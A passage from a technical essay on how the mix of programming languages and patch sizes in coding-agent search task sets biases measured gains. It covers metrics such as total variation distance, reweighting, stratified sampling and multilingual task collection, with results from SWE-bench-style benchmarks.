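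The projects in SWE-bench Pro provide better evidence. ELITE's final DeepSeek agent improved on eight of the 11, did equally well on two and got worse on one. No two languages together account for more than seven projects, so the improvements must have reached at least three of the four languages. However, the smallest projects have only two or three tasks each, so a single result can turn a tie into an improvement.

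ELITE also improved mini-swe-agent, an established open-source scaffold that was less crude to begin with. When Ren and colleagues applied ELITE to it with Claude Opus 5.5, the score rose from 71.7% to 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro, from 70.0% to 78.0% on Verified and from 72.0% to 78.0% on Polyglot. This was one search, and the gains on Verified and Polyglot are four and three tasks. But the gains make it less likely that ELITE's transfer depends entirely on repairing one poor file editor. DGM and HGM were not run with this scaffold, so it isn't clear whether their improvements would have transferred better from the same starting point.

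The prompts may also contribute. ELITE's instructions forbid parsers made for a specific benchmark, and in the main comparison, the initial agent's task prompt includes an instruction not to assume a language. DGM and HGM began with the same agent, so the instruction about language can't explain ELITE's lead. The instructions for proposing and merging changes could explain it, but no variant removes the ban on benchmark-specific tools to test this.

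### An experiment that would isolate the mix

The next test that would take the least compute is to run the finished DGM and HGM agents, along with their starting agent, on new tasks from SWE-bench Pro, without a new search. Ren and colleagues used 60 of the 731 public tasks, which leaves 671. The test could use 200 of these, with the same shares of languages and projects as the search set. If the gain stayed near 27 points, the agents had not merely adapted to the 60 tasks, and the difference in gains would come from how Pro differs from the other benchmarks. If most of the gain disappeared, adaptation to the 60 tasks would be the better explanation.

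Measuring the effect of language requires changing the language of the tasks while keeping everything else as similar as possible. One set of searches would use only Python tasks and another only TypeScript tasks. Both sets would use the same model, prompts, number of rounds and number of tasks, with similar patch sizes, types of work and numbers of projects. Every final agent would then attempt new Python and TypeScript tasks from projects that neither set of searches had used.

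Let *P* be the average scores of the agents that practised on Python, and *T* those of the agents that practised on TypeScript. The effect of practising on the matching language is

specialisation = (*P* on Python − *P* on TypeScript) − (*T* on Python − *T* on TypeScript)

Suppose the Python-trained agents score 60% on Python and 40% on TypeScript, while the others score 57% and 45%. The gaps between the Python and TypeScript scores are 20 and 12 points, so the specialisation is 8 points. If the TypeScript tasks are harder for everyone, both gaps grow equally and the result stays the same. If one group of searches produced better agents overall, both of its scores rise equally and the result again stays the same. Most of the experiments above compare one agent's scores on two benchmarks, which doesn't correct for either effect.

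Five searches with each language would probably be enough to detect an effect of that size. In the DeepSeek experiments, the standard deviation between searches on Verified was 1.2 points for DGM and 3.1 for HGM. If the standard deviation is 3 points in each language and the two scores vary independently, the standard error of the specialisation is about 2.7 points. An effect of 8 points would be easy to distinguish from zero, but one of 3 points would not. The test sets would need a few hundred tasks in each language to avoid adding much more noise.

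Such an experiment is now affordable. Ren and colleagues put the cost of a DGM search with DeepSeek at about $45 for 810 task evaluations, or less than 6 cents each. Ten searches would cost about $450. Running the ten final agents on 200 new tasks in each language would add about $220, if those tasks cost no more than the ones in SWE-bench Pro. The total would be about 3% of the cost that Zhang and colleagues estimated for their single SWE-bench run.

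The same design could compare single-file and multi-file tasks, or test both factors at once with four kinds of search set. Testing both would double the number of searches, but unlike a language comparison, it would show whether an agent that practised on large Python changes does better on a large TypeScript change than one that practised on small TypeScript fixes.

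## Measuring the skew and its effect on scores

A developer can check a finished system for composition bias without running a new search. They need the list of search tasks, a description of the intended work, and the results on each task for the first and last versions of the system.

### Labelling the tasks

The developer first labels each task by language, number of files in the reference patch, repository and type of work. The language label should come from the files the patch edits, because a mostly Python project may have a TypeScript front end.

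Raw file counts are misleading. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by coding agents, notes that a lock file (a generated list of exact dependency versions) can make a one-file fix look like a multi-file one. The study's coders therefore read every fix with at least two production files (943 fixes in one of its sets) and judged whether the files changed together for a single purpose. Excluding lock files, generated files and tests by name is faster, but such rules need checking. For example, the pattern that Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) use in *SWE-rebench V2* to separate tests from other code would, as printed, also match a file called `latest.ts`.

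*What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026) found that 71 of the 500 reference patches in SWE-bench Verified touch two or more files, so 86% of the tasks are single-file.

A file count treats a patch with 99 changed lines in one file and one in another like an even split. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, measure the evenness of a patch with normalised entropy:

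H = −(1 / log₂ n) × Σ p_k log₂ p_k

Here n is the number of files and p_k is the share of changed lines in file k. Single-file patches score 0 by definition. For two files, a 99/1 split scores 0.08, a 90/10 split scores 0.47 and an even split scores 1. An even split over ten files also scores 1, so the developer still needs the file count to distinguish these patches.

Labels for the type of work can also be too coarse. Shayanfar and colleagues compared 2,487 Python tasks from five benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks, FeatBench and FeatureBench, have similar proportions of features and fixes. But the patches in FeatBench modify existing functions without adding or deleting any, while FeatureBench removes at least 100 lines from a project and the agent has to restore the missing behaviour. A team that mostly adjusts existing features would learn more from FeatBench.

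The next step is to count the tasks with each combination of labels, since separate totals for each label can hide an empty combination such as multi-file TypeScript. But seven languages, three patch sizes and three types of work make 63 combinations, so a benchmark of 500 tasks averages only about eight per combination. It makes sense to keep the combinations that are common in the intended work and merge the others.

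### Choosing a target mix

A company's own completed changes are probably the best starting point. Shayanfar and colleagues recommend keeping the original request, the code as it was before the change, the accepted patch and the tests. If the request or tests are missing, they advise recording that and keeping the change, because leaving such changes out could make the evaluation easier than the real work. Merged changes also omit work that developers abandoned, and they include routine updates that nobody would give to an agent.

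Logs of how developers use an agent are closer to the work it will receive, but they depend on how good the agent already is. If it handles multi-file TypeScript changes badly, developers will make those changes themselves, and the logs will understate the demand for them. A search set with the same mix of tasks as the logs would then also give those changes too little weight.

A developer without either source has to use public figures. GitHub's yearly Octoverse report ranks languages by the number of people who contribute code in them, so someone who makes one small change a month counts as much as someone who makes fifty large ones. The ranking also doesn't show how many files a typical change touches.

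Collections of tasks provide more detail about each change but cover a small part of public work. Badertdinov and colleagues started with 29.5 million pull requests. Only 29% included tests, and 2.7% both included tests and were linked to an issue. Further filtering left 32,079 tasks in 20 languages, about 0.1% of the original pull requests. Python makes up 21.6% of the tasks and Go 20.6%. The median task changes three files and 34 lines, and a tenth change at least nine files.

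Even these shares partly reflect the team's choices. The team applied looser criteria to repositories in less common languages, to avoid losing the few that exist. It also required every project to run in a single container, which excludes systems that need several services or an outside database.

The developer also has to decide whether to measure shares by number of tasks or by hours. Suppose a team makes 90 small Python fixes a month at 20 minutes each, and 10 TypeScript changes at four hours each. TypeScript accounts for 10% of the changes but 57% of the hours. A search set split 90/10 matches the team's task counts but greatly underweights TypeScript by time. If the aim is to save developers' time, hours are the better basis.

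### The distance between two mixes

Total variation distance summarises the difference between two mixes in one number:

D = ½ Σ |w_g − p_g|

Here w_g is a group's share of the search set and p_g is its share of the target mix. For a 90/10 set and a 50/50 target, D is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. D is also the share of tasks the developer would have to replace to match the target, which is 24 of the 60 tasks in the earlier examples with 54 Python and 6 TypeScript tasks.

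An all-Python search set has a distance of 0.5 from the same target. The 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks that Ren and colleagues used are only somewhat closer, at 0.33, although their languages are much more varied. The set has 15 Go tasks and 5 JavaScript tasks that this developer doesn't need, so 20 of the 60 tasks would have to change.

The distance D also limits how far the skew can move an average score. The overrepresented groups have a total surplus of D, and the underrepresented groups have an equal total shortfall. Changing from one mix to the other therefore shifts a fraction D of the weight between groups, so the average can move by at most D times the difference between the highest and lowest group scores.

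The same limit applies to the bias in a measured improvement, using each group's change in score instead of its score. In the opening example, Python gained 10 points and TypeScript lost 30, a difference of 40 points, so the limit is 0.4 × 40 = 16 points. The bias there was also 16 points, because the bias always equals the limit when there are only two groups.

D depends on how the developer groups the tasks. In the earlier example, the set has 50 multi-file Python tasks and 50 single-file TypeScript tasks, while the target is half single-file Python and half multi-file TypeScript. D is 0 when the tasks are grouped by language alone or by number of files alone. When they are grouped by both, D is 1, the maximum, because the two mixes have no kind of task in common.

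If the tasks in SWE-rebench V2 were the target, SWE-bench Verified's distance from that target would be 0.78 by language, because all of Verified's tasks are in Python. The distance by number of files would be at least 0.36, because at least half of the SWE-rebench V2 tasks involve changes to three or more files, while only 14% of Verified's involve more than one. The file figure assumes that neither count includes test files.

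### Scores by language

Badertdinov and colleagues ran each of seven models three times on 60 randomly chosen tasks in each of five languages. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.5, which has since had several successors.

| Language | Average resolve rate | 95% interval | Solved in at least one of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 36.1% | 24.0–48.3% | 36.7% |
| Rust | 28.9% | 18.4–39.4% | 38.3% |
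| JavaScript | 26.7% | 16.0–37.3% | 31.7% |
| Scala | 19.4% | 11.0–27.9% | 31.7% |
| Go | 15.0% | 7.3–22.7% | 25.0% |

The same agent would score 34.0% if Python made up 90% of the tasks and Go 10%, but 25.6% if the two languages had equal shares. The 8.4-point difference comes entirely from the mix. It is the 0.4 difference in Python's share multiplied by the 21.1-point gap between the agent's scores in the two languages.

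The gap between Python and Go is probably not all due to chance, but it could be anywhere from about 7 to 35 points. The 9-point gap between Python and JavaScript could easily be due to chance. Running each task three times barely narrowed the Python interval because the agent solved nearly the same Python tasks every time, so a more precise estimate would have required more tasks.

The agent was less consistent on Go. It solved 15% of the tasks on an average run but 25% at least once, and the gap with Python shrinks to 12 points when counting tasks solved at least once. So Opus 4.5 did worse in Go partly because it was unreliable on tasks it could sometimes solve. A scaffold that makes several attempts and picks well among them might recover some of those tasks.

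That study had no TypeScript group, but several later ones do. In *Claw-SWE-Bench* (June 2026), GPT-5.5 resolved 78.0% of the Python tasks and 79.1% of the JavaScript or TypeScript tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 resolved 82.0% and 81.4%. Skewing the task set toward either group would barely change either model's average. All 11 models did worst on Go, so leaving Go out would raise every model's average.

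*SWE-Bench ProMax* (August 2026) tests large refactoring tasks. On the TypeScript tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 53.6%, a higher score than any model got on Python, while Gemini 3 Pro resolved none. The paper suggests that differences in training data may explain this spread. A language that is easy for one model can be very hard for another, so an audit has to use the model that the system will run on.

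In *LoLBench* (2026), a September benchmark of long proposals for changes to large software systems, the best of 28 agents resolved 32.0% of the Python tasks, but no agent resolved a TypeScript task. In *Zero2Repo* (2026), also from September, agents build whole repositories from scratch. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, solved every Python task and one of two TypeScript tasks, and it passed at least 96% of the hidden tests on the other. With only two TypeScript tasks, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 9% to 91%, so the result provides almost no information about TypeScript.

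On ordinary issues, recent models seem to do about as well in TypeScript and JavaScript as in Python. The large gap appears in *LoLBench*, where the changes are much bigger, so these results don't support a general claim that agents are weak at TypeScript. Counting tasks only by language could miss the combination of language and change size that agents struggle with.

The choice of score can also change how the languages rank. In *LoLBench*, agents resolved no TypeScript tasks but passed an average of 21.7% of the tests that a correct change should fix. For Java, where the best agents resolved some tasks, the average was 6.0%. In *SWE-Nexus* (2026), JavaScript had the lowest mean resolve rate, 12.7%, but Go had the lowest score when partial solutions counted. An audit should report the share of tests passed alongside the resolve rate, especially for groups with resolve rates near zero, because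 a system could improve on them without fully solving any task.

### Scores by number of files

*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) contains 48 tasks built from successive releases of seven Python projects. The agent receives the release notes and has to make all the changes they describe. The reference patches edit an average of 21 files and 611 lines.

GPT-5 resolved 21% of these tasks with the SWE-agent scaffold, compared with 65% on SWE-bench Verified. In the paper's 2026 version, GPT-5.2 resolved 23%, compared with 73% on Verified, and GPT-5.4 resolved 25%. With 48 tasks, a score of 25% has a 95% confidence interval from 15% to 39%. The differences among these models could therefore be due to chance, but the drop from Verified is much too large to be.

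The abstract gives 25% as the best result, but the paper's own results include 39.6% for GLM-4.7 with the SWE-agent scaffold. With OpenHands, the same model resolved only 4.2%, which is 17 fewer of the 48 tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 25% with both scaffolds. The scaffold's effect on scores for large changes can therefore depend heavily on the model.

The number of changes in each task is a simpler explanation for the drop from 65% to 21% than an inability to coordinate changes across files. A release combines many separate changes, and a task counts as resolved only if all of its tests pass, an average of 874 per task. An agent that resolves 65% of single issues would resolve four independent issues in a row only 18% of the time, and many *SWE-EVO* tasks contain far more than four changes. The 64% of tasks that no combination of model and scaffold resolved averaged about 15 linked pull requests,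 compared with fewer than two for the easiest group. More than 60% of GPT-5's failures came from not following the release notes correctly, according to labels assigned by a language model.

Comparing tasks of similar kinds avoids some of this problem. Shayanfar and colleagues ran six combinations of model and scaffold on their 2,487 tasks. In all six, patches tended to be less evenly spread in resolved runs than in unresolved ones. The association between entropy and success ranged from 0.23 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they pooled five benchmarks, one of which supplied 56% of the tasks, so differences between the benchmarks' repositories, instructions or tests could explain some of the association.

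Their charts also show how the resolved runs are distributed, not the success rate. If an agent resolved half of the single-file tasks in Verified and half of the multi-file ones, 86% of its successes would still be single-file tasks, because single-file tasks make up 86% of the benchmark.

Anyone with an agent's results for each task in Verified could compare the 429 single-file tasks with the 71 multi-file ones. If the agent resolved about 60% of both groups, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points, so the comparison could detect only gaps of about 13 points or more. Both groups come from the same 12 projects and the same selection process, but the multi-file tasks are probably harder in other ways too.

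### Gaps that don't come from neglect

A low score for a task group doesn't prove that the search neglected the group. The tasks may be harder, as with the *SWE-EVO* releases, or their tests may be worse.

Badertdinov and colleagues used a language model to look for defects in their tasks, such as tests that require a function name that isn't in the issue. They compared clean and defective tasks with similar languages and patch sizes. With three attempts per task, Gemini 3 Flash solved 34% of the clean tasks and 4% of the defective ones. If a fifth of a benchmark's Python tasks and half of its Go tasks were defective, an agent with these success rates would score 28% on Python and 19% on Go, even if it was equally good at both languages.

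Environments can also fail in ways that depend on the programming language. A C++ project has to be rebuilt after every patch, or the tests will run the old program and reject a correct fix. Badertdinov and colleagues had their setup agent add the rebuild commands. Shayanfar and colleagues advise recording runs that fail to start or finish separately from runs that fail the tests. If most failures in a group come from runs that didn't start or finish, the developer should repair the environment before drawing any conclusion about the agent.

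### Familiarity with the repositories

The model may also know some repositories better than others. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models the text of an issue and the name of the project, but no code or list of files, and asked which file needed to change. The table gives the results for OpenAI's o3, the most accurate model on Verified.

| Source of the issues | Share for which o3 named a correct file |
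|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% |
| Other tasks in SWE-bench | 69% |
| Newer issues from three SWE-bench projects | 59% |
| Two other Python projects, pandas and PyTorch | 52% |
| C# projects | 30% |

These figures come from the paper's chart. For the newer issues, the paper's text gives a somewhat higher range across the models.

Some issues mention the file, which makes the question easy. When Liang and colleagues removed issues containing file paths or import statements, o3 still scored 70% on Verified and 46% on pandas and PyTorch. The lower score on newer issues from the same projects suggests the models partly remember individual issues. Knowledge of a project's layout could explain some of the remaining advantage, but two outside projects are a small sample, and Django's file names may just be easier to guess.

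Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, ran a stricter test in which the model had to name every file that the reference patch edits, given only the issue text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 65% of the tasks in Verified and on 12% of 500 issues from the BeetleBox dataset, which were drawn from five other popular Python projects. They conclude that the Verified tasks were probably in the model's training data.

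Part of this gap comes from the mix of tasks, because naming every file is much easier when there is only one. In another part of the experiment, where the model also received a list of the project's files, it named at least one correct file for 69% of BeetleBox issues but all of them for only 21%. These two measures can differ only when a patch edits several files, so at least 48% of BeetleBox issues have multi-file patches, compared with 14% of Verified.

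If naming one correct file is enough, Claude scores 73% on Verified and 43% on BeetleBox from the issue text alone, a smaller gap than the original 65% and 12%. This measure favours BeetleBox, because a patch with more files gives the model more chances to be right. Claude does better on Verified under both this measure and the original one, which favours Verified, so its familiarity with Verified is probably real but smaller than the headline figures suggest.

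The low C# score in the table suggests that this advantage may be smaller in other languages, so a gap between Python and TypeScript could exist before the search begins.

### Comparing gains

Each group's improvement is the clearest sign of where a search directed its effort. Familiarity with a project raises scores both before and after the search, so much of its effect cancels out of the gain. A constant difference in difficulty also cancels out.

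The table shows a hypothetical audit of a system, with 100 tasks in each group. Both versions of the system use the same model and attempt the same tasks.

| Task group | First version solved | Last version solved | Newly solved | Newly failed | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-file Python | 50 | 70 | 25 | 5 | +20 ± 10 |
| Multi-file Python | 25 | 45 | 24 | 4 | +20 ± 10 |
| One-file TypeScript | 68 | 70 | 5 | 3 | +2 ± 6 |
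| Multi-file TypeScript | 20 | 18 | 6 | 8 | −2 ± 7 |

The gains show that the search improved both kinds of Python task by the same amount and did little or nothing for TypeScript. The final scores misleadingly suggest that the system treats both languages equally but neglects multi-file Python, because one-file Python and one-file TypeScript are tied at 70%, while multi-file Python is 25 points lower.

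The intervals in the table are calculated from the tasks whose result changed. With *b* newly solved tasks, *c* newly failed tasks and *n* tasks in the group, the standard error of the gain is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*, and the intervals are about twice this. Some results would change even if the developer ran the same agent twice, so it helps to rerun the first version and count how many do.

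A group that starts with a high score has less room to improve. The first version failed 50 one-file Python tasks. The last version solved half of those but failed a tenth of the tasks the first had solved. The same rates would have raised the one-file TypeScript score by about 9 points, since only 32 of its tasks were unsolved at the start. The smaller room for improvement therefore explains about half of the difference between Python's gain of 20 points and TypeScript's gain of 2. The predicted TypeScript gain of 9 points is still just above the interval for the observed gain.

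Unsolvable tasks also shrink gains. If 30% of a group's tasks have tests that reject correct solutions, a change that adds 20 points on the other tasks adds only 14 points to the group's score. The developer should remove tasks with known defects from both versions' results before comparing groups.

The effect of familiarity doesn't cancel out completely either. A better tool for finding files helps less in a project where the model can already guess which file it needs, so familiar Python projects could show a smaller gain than unfamiliar TypeScript ones. A tool that helps the model use what it remembers would have the opposite effect. If the system trains the model's weights, the model's familiarity with a project can also change during the search.

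The developer can test for this by splitting the Python tasks into two groups, one from well-known benchmark projects and one from projects the model is less likely to know. If both groups gain about 20 points and TypeScript gains none, familiarity probably doesn't explain the difference between languages. If only the well-known projects improve, the search may have specialised in those projects, or in using the model's memory of them, and the developer can't attribute the difference to the language mix alone.

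Running both versions on all 400 tasks takes 800 runs. At the price that Ren and colleagues reported for DeepSeek, this would cost about $45, as much as one of their DGM searches.

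## Correcting the task set: adding tasks and changing their weights

A developer who finds that a search neglected TypeScript can change the task set before the next search. The easiest correction is to add up the results differently, which requires no new tasks.

### Reweighting the scores

Survey statisticians face a similar problem when too few young people answer a questionnaire. They count each young person's answers more heavily until the group has the same share of the results as of the population. This method is called post-stratification. For a task set, let n_g be the number of tasks in a group and p_g the group's share of the target mix. Each task in the group gets the weight

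w = p_g / n_g

The weights in each group add up to p_g, so the score becomes Σ p_g s_g, the average of the groups' resolve rates weighted by the target mix. With 54 Python tasks, 6 TypeScript tasks and an even target mix, each Python task counts for 0.9% of the score and each TypeScript task for 8.3%.

The new score is noisier because half of it depends on six tasks. If the results are independent and each has variance *v*, the weighted average has variance *v* × Σw² / (Σw)². A plain average of *n* tasks has variance *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted tasks that would be just as precise:

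n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

Here the weights add up to 1 and Σw² is 0.25/54 + 0.25/6, or about 0.046, so the score from the 60 tasks is about as precise as one from 22 equally weighted tasks. The standard error of the score rises from 6.5 to 10.8 points.

In this example, the correction is worth the extra noise. Change B from the earlier example raises the TypeScript resolve rate by 30 points, and change C raises the Python rate by 5 points but lowers the TypeScript rate by 30. The table shows how often a rule that keeps any agent scoring above its parent would keep each change, using the same approximations as before.

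| Search set and weights | Effective number of tasks | Keeps B | Keeps C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54/6, every task counts equally | 60 | 63% | 57% |
| 54/6, TypeScript weighted to 30% | 42 | 79% | 31% |
| 54/6, TypeScript weighted to 50% | 22 | 84% | 21% |
| 30/30, every task counts equally | 60 | 95% | 9% |

The second row is a compromise that limits how much any task can count. It reduces the noise but leaves some of the bias, and here it makes more mistakes than full reweighting. An even set of tasks does much better than either.

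Reweighting can't help a group that has no tasks. DGM's SWE-bench search set, for example, has no TypeScript tasks. A program that skips empty groups and rescales the others would still produce a "corrected" score, but for DGM that score would still come entirely from Python tasks.

When a group has only a few tasks, its scores are noisy, and a search that selects the highest score will tend to select lucky agents. If 80 equally good agents had independent scores, the highest score would exceed the agents' true score by about 16 points with equal weights and 26 points after full reweighting. The winner would usually be an agent that was lucky on the six TypeScript tasks.

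The system can also overfit to those tasks. Suppose the developer also uses the target mix to choose which failures to diagnose. In the 54/6 set, an agent that solves half of each group fails only three TypeScript tasks. If it kept failing the same three for 80 rounds, 40 proposals would start from them, about 13 from each. The resulting tools might help with those tasks but not with other TypeScript projects.

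### Sampling by group

Stratified sampling avoids much of this noise by fixing the number of tasks in each group before the search, then drawing tasks at random within each group. The number depends on how precise each group's score has to be. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n) on either side of the resolve rate s, where n is the number of tasks in the group. At a resolve rate near 50%, an interval of ±20 points requires 24 tasks, ±10 points requires 96, and ±5 points requires 384.

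Evaluating an agent on four groups of 96 tasks would cost about $21 at the price Ren and colleagues reported for DeepSeek, so a search with 80 agents would cost about $1,700.

These numbers assume that the tasks are independent, but an agent that can't run one project's tests will probably fail most of that project's tasks. If each project supplies *m* tasks and results within a project have correlation ρ, then *n* tasks are equivalent to only n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 96 tasks are equivalent to 38 if they come from six projects and 87 if they come from 48. A developer should therefore spread each group over many projects.

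A developer with a fixed budget has to decide whether the average or the group scores matter more. The average is most precise when the number of tasks in each group is proportional to

p_g × √(s_g(1 − s_g)) / √c_g

where c_g is the cost of running one task. Suppose the target mix is even, both groups are half solved, and a TypeScript task costs four times as much as a Python task because of its builds. A budget that would pay for 60 Python tasks is then best spent on 20 Python and 10 TypeScript tasks, with a standard error of 9.7 points. Buying 12 of each gives 10.2 points. The even split is barely worse for the average and makes the two group scores equally precise.

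The split of tasks matters more when one group is rare. If TypeScript makes up 10% of the target mix and all tasks cost the same to run, 54 Python and 6 TypeScript tasks give the best estimate of the average score. But the interval for TypeScript is ±40 points, too wide to detect most drops in TypeScript performance. With 40 Python and 20 TypeScript tasks, weighted to match the target mix, that interval shrinks to ±22 points, while the effective sample size for the average falls only from 60 to 48.

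The developer should also draw tasks from every group at each stage of scoring. In the earlier example, an agent had to solve five of ten tasks to continue. When all ten were in Python, the harmful change C passed more often than the useful change B. With five tasks in each language, C passed 29% of the time and B 92%.

*SWE-Bench++* (Wang, Ramalho and colleagues, 2025) used stratified sampling to choose 1,782 of 11,133 tasks, with between 96 and 280 for each language or pair of related languages. Some of the chosen tasks seem to be missing from the results. The sample lists 100 PHP tasks, but four models scored 42.9% on PHP, and a score based on 100 tasks would be a whole percentage. All nine models' PHP scores are consistent with 14 tasks. With 14 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 42.9% runs from about 21% to 67%, so developers need to check how many tasks they scored as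 well as how many they sampled.

### Collecting tasks in more languages

If a group has too few tasks, the developer has to find more. SWE-rebench V2, the collection by Badertdinov and colleagues, shows how to do this automatically. Their program selects pull requests that have tests and a linked issue, then drops less active projects. In TypeScript, this second step removes 82% of the projects but only 19% of the candidate tasks, which saves a lot of setup work. About 584,000 pull requests remain across all languages.

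Next, a coding agent tries to install each project and run its tests. It starts from a standard container for the project's language, reads the documentation and build files, and revises its commands when something fails. It does this once per project, and the program reuses the commands for all of the project's tasks. A language model writes a parser that turns the test output into a list of passes and failures.

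The program then separates each pull request into changes to tests and changes to other code. It runs the full test suite with only the new tests added, and again after adding the developers' solution. It keeps a task if at least one test fails in the first run and passes in the second, which leaves 41,349 tasks. Three language models then judge whether each issue is clear enough to act on, and the program keeps the task only if all three judge it clear enough. It also drops tasks whose results vary over three runs, which leaves 32,079.

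Most candidates are lost during setup and test runs, partly because the agent gets only one attempt per project and succeeds on about a fifth of projects. In a trial on 103 projects, one attempt succeeded 27% of the time, while ten attempts produced at least one success for 63% of the projects. Extra attempts could be practical for a developer who needs only a few hundred TypeScript tasks.

*RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended SWE-bench-Live, a regularly updated collection of Python tasks, to other languages. A language model first rejects issues that give away the solution or omit something the tests require. One agent then installs and compiles the project, and a second checks that most of its tests pass. A third writes short commands for rebuilding the project, running the tests and reading the results. The table shows how many tasks remained in each language.

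| Language | Pull requests | After the issue check | Built, with readable test results | Valid tasks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 700 | 300 | 206 | 138 | 20% |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 1,300 | 493 | 405 | 219 | 17% |
| Java | 1,200 | 508 | 372 | 160 | 13% |
| Rust | 1,300 | 585 | 342 | 171 | 13% |
| C and C++ | 2,200 | 997 | 710 | 253 | 12% |
| C# | 1,400 | 437 | 383 | 136 | 10% |
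| Python (older version) | 1,200 | 693 | 528 | 100 | 8% |

JavaScript and TypeScript kept a larger share of their candidate tasks than Python did, although the Python figures come from an earlier version of the system. Setup for JavaScript and TypeScript cost about $1.73 in model fees per attempt, or roughly $4 per valid task. SWE-Bench++ produced a usable environment for similar shares of TypeScript and Python candidates (40% and 41%). With tools like these, TypeScript tasks need not be much harder to collect than Python ones.

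Some pipelines have more trouble building environments for languages other than Python. SWE-Bench++ succeeded for only 10% of C# candidates, so equal numbers of candidates would produce about four Python environments for every C# one. A developer therefore has to sample from the collected tasks to get the target mix.

Grouping languages under one label can also hide a gap. Li and colleagues count JavaScript and TypeScript together, but Xu, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *SWE-Compass* that agents did notably worse in TypeScript than in JavaScript. Li and colleagues also accept only projects where one language makes up more than 60% of the code. This excludes a project that is half Python and half TypeScript, where a change might well involve both languages.

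### Whether automatic collection favours small changes

Collecting tasks automatically could add more programming languages and still bring back the bias towards small, easily tested changes. The best way to check would be to compare the pull requests a collection program kept with those it rejected, but Badertdinov and colleagues report patch sizes only for the tasks they kept, as do Wang and colleagues for SWE-Bench++.

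The sizes of the kept tasks are fairly reassuring. Xu and colleagues list an average of 3.3 changed files per task for the Python part of SWE-bench-Live, compared with 1.3 for SWE-bench Verified, so automatic collection doesn't have to produce small tasks. Adding languages doesn't ensure larger tasks, since SWE-bench Multilingual also averages only 1.3.

In SWE-Bench++, 61% of tasks change at least five files and none changes only one. The count probably includes test files, because every pull request in the collection had to change tests. A task listed with two files may need changes to only one file of non-test code, so these figures aren't comparable with those for Verified.

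Large projects can still drop out when a build exceeds its time or memory limits. Li and colleagues allowed 30 minutes per command. In JavaScript and TypeScript, running out of time or memory caused about a fifth of the failed builds, but few builds failed, so this removed only about 2% of the tasks that reached the build stage, compared with about 11% in C and C++. The 2% loss is too small to suggest a strong bias against large TypeScript projects, at least among those that passed the earlier filters.

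The bias towards easily tested work is harder to remove, because all of these programs need a test that fails before the developers' solution is applied and passes afterwards. New features are a particular problem in compiled languages, because a test that calls a function that doesn't exist yet may stop the project from compiling, and a simple program will then discard the task as broken. In SWE-Bench++, Wang and colleagues instead treat this build failure as a sign of a new feature. They keep the task if the new tests pass with the developers' solution, and they add any function names the agent needs to the task description. In a sample of 488 tasks, 31% of the code changes implemented new features.

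Tasks that don't involve making a failing test pass need another measure of success. For performance improvements, Xu and colleagues require the agent's code to pass its test in less than 80% of the original time. For test writing, they measure how much of the code the new tests run. They also create deployment tasks by removing or replacing dependencies in a working setup. Collecting this broader set of tasks took more human effort. Only about 2% of their automatic builds succeeded, and 30 experts raised the success rate to about 8%.

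There is some evidence that adding such tasks helps systems that train a model's weights. Wang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on 5,016 Python examples from SWE-smith. The model solved 5 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual, none of which is in Python. After they added 145 examples from SWE-Bench++, it solved 11, and with 800 it solved 20. The experiment had no comparison group with extra Python examples, so the gain could be due to more data or harder tasks rather than a better mix of languages.

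### Synthetic and translated tasks

Some combinations, such as multi-file TypeScript refactoring, may remain rare even after a large search of GitHub. Synthetic tasks can fill these gaps cheaply. Yang and colleagues made all of SWE-smith's tasks for $1,360 and about 20 hours of human work. They installed each project once and then added many different bugs to it, so they didn't have to rebuild old versions.

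One of SWE-smith's methods uses a language model to undo a real pull request in the current code. A developer could apply this method to multi-file TypeScript changes, and the resulting tasks would keep much of the original changes' structure. However, the developer would have to check the compiler's output. If undoing a change creates a type error in every affected file, the agent gets a list of places to fix that the original programmers did not have.

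*SWE-at-Scale* (2026) learns from past bug fixes to generate new executable tasks. Most benchmarks already have plenty of bug fixes, so this approach may do little to add feature or refactoring tasks. DeepSWE, another new collection, has 113 original tasks with newly written solutions, drawn from 91 projects in five languages. Writing tasks from scratch gives a developer more control over their size and type, but it is hard to do for thousands of tasks.

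A developer can also add tasks by having a language model translate the code, tests and description of a Python task into TypeScript. This works well for comparing languages because the problem stays the same, as it does in the exercises Polyglot repeats across languages.

However, a translated task keeps the structure of the original. A fix to one Python function becomes a fix to one TypeScript function, with no shared types to update and no packages to rebuild. Translating 50 single-file Python tasks adds 50 single-file TypeScript tasks and leaves the multi-file group empty. A tool that finds callers in other packages would still not raise an agent's score, so the search could discard it.

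Translating an existing exercise also adds less information than adding an independent task. If the correlation between an agent's results on the two versions is 0.6, then by the earlier formula with *m* = 2, 30 exercises in two languages are worth about 38 independent tasks, not 60. The correlation makes comparisons between the languages more precise because shared difficulty cancels out, but it makes the average less precise.

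### Disagreement over the target mix

All of these corrections depend on a target mix, and arguably no single mix is right. Badertdinov and colleagues keep whatever passes their filters, while Wang and colleagues set the number of SWE-Bench++ tasks for each language. Xu and colleagues balance eight types of work, then adjust the languages to match open-source practice. There is no particular reason to expect any of these mixes to represent a bank's private code or a small web company's.

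The choice can change which system looks best. The table uses the SWE-Bench++ results for two models from 2025, where a task counts as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds.

| Mix | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Published total | 34.6% | 36.2% |
| Nine language groups counted equally | 35.5% | 40.9% |
| Half Python, half JavaScript and TypeScript | 38.6% | 34.5% |
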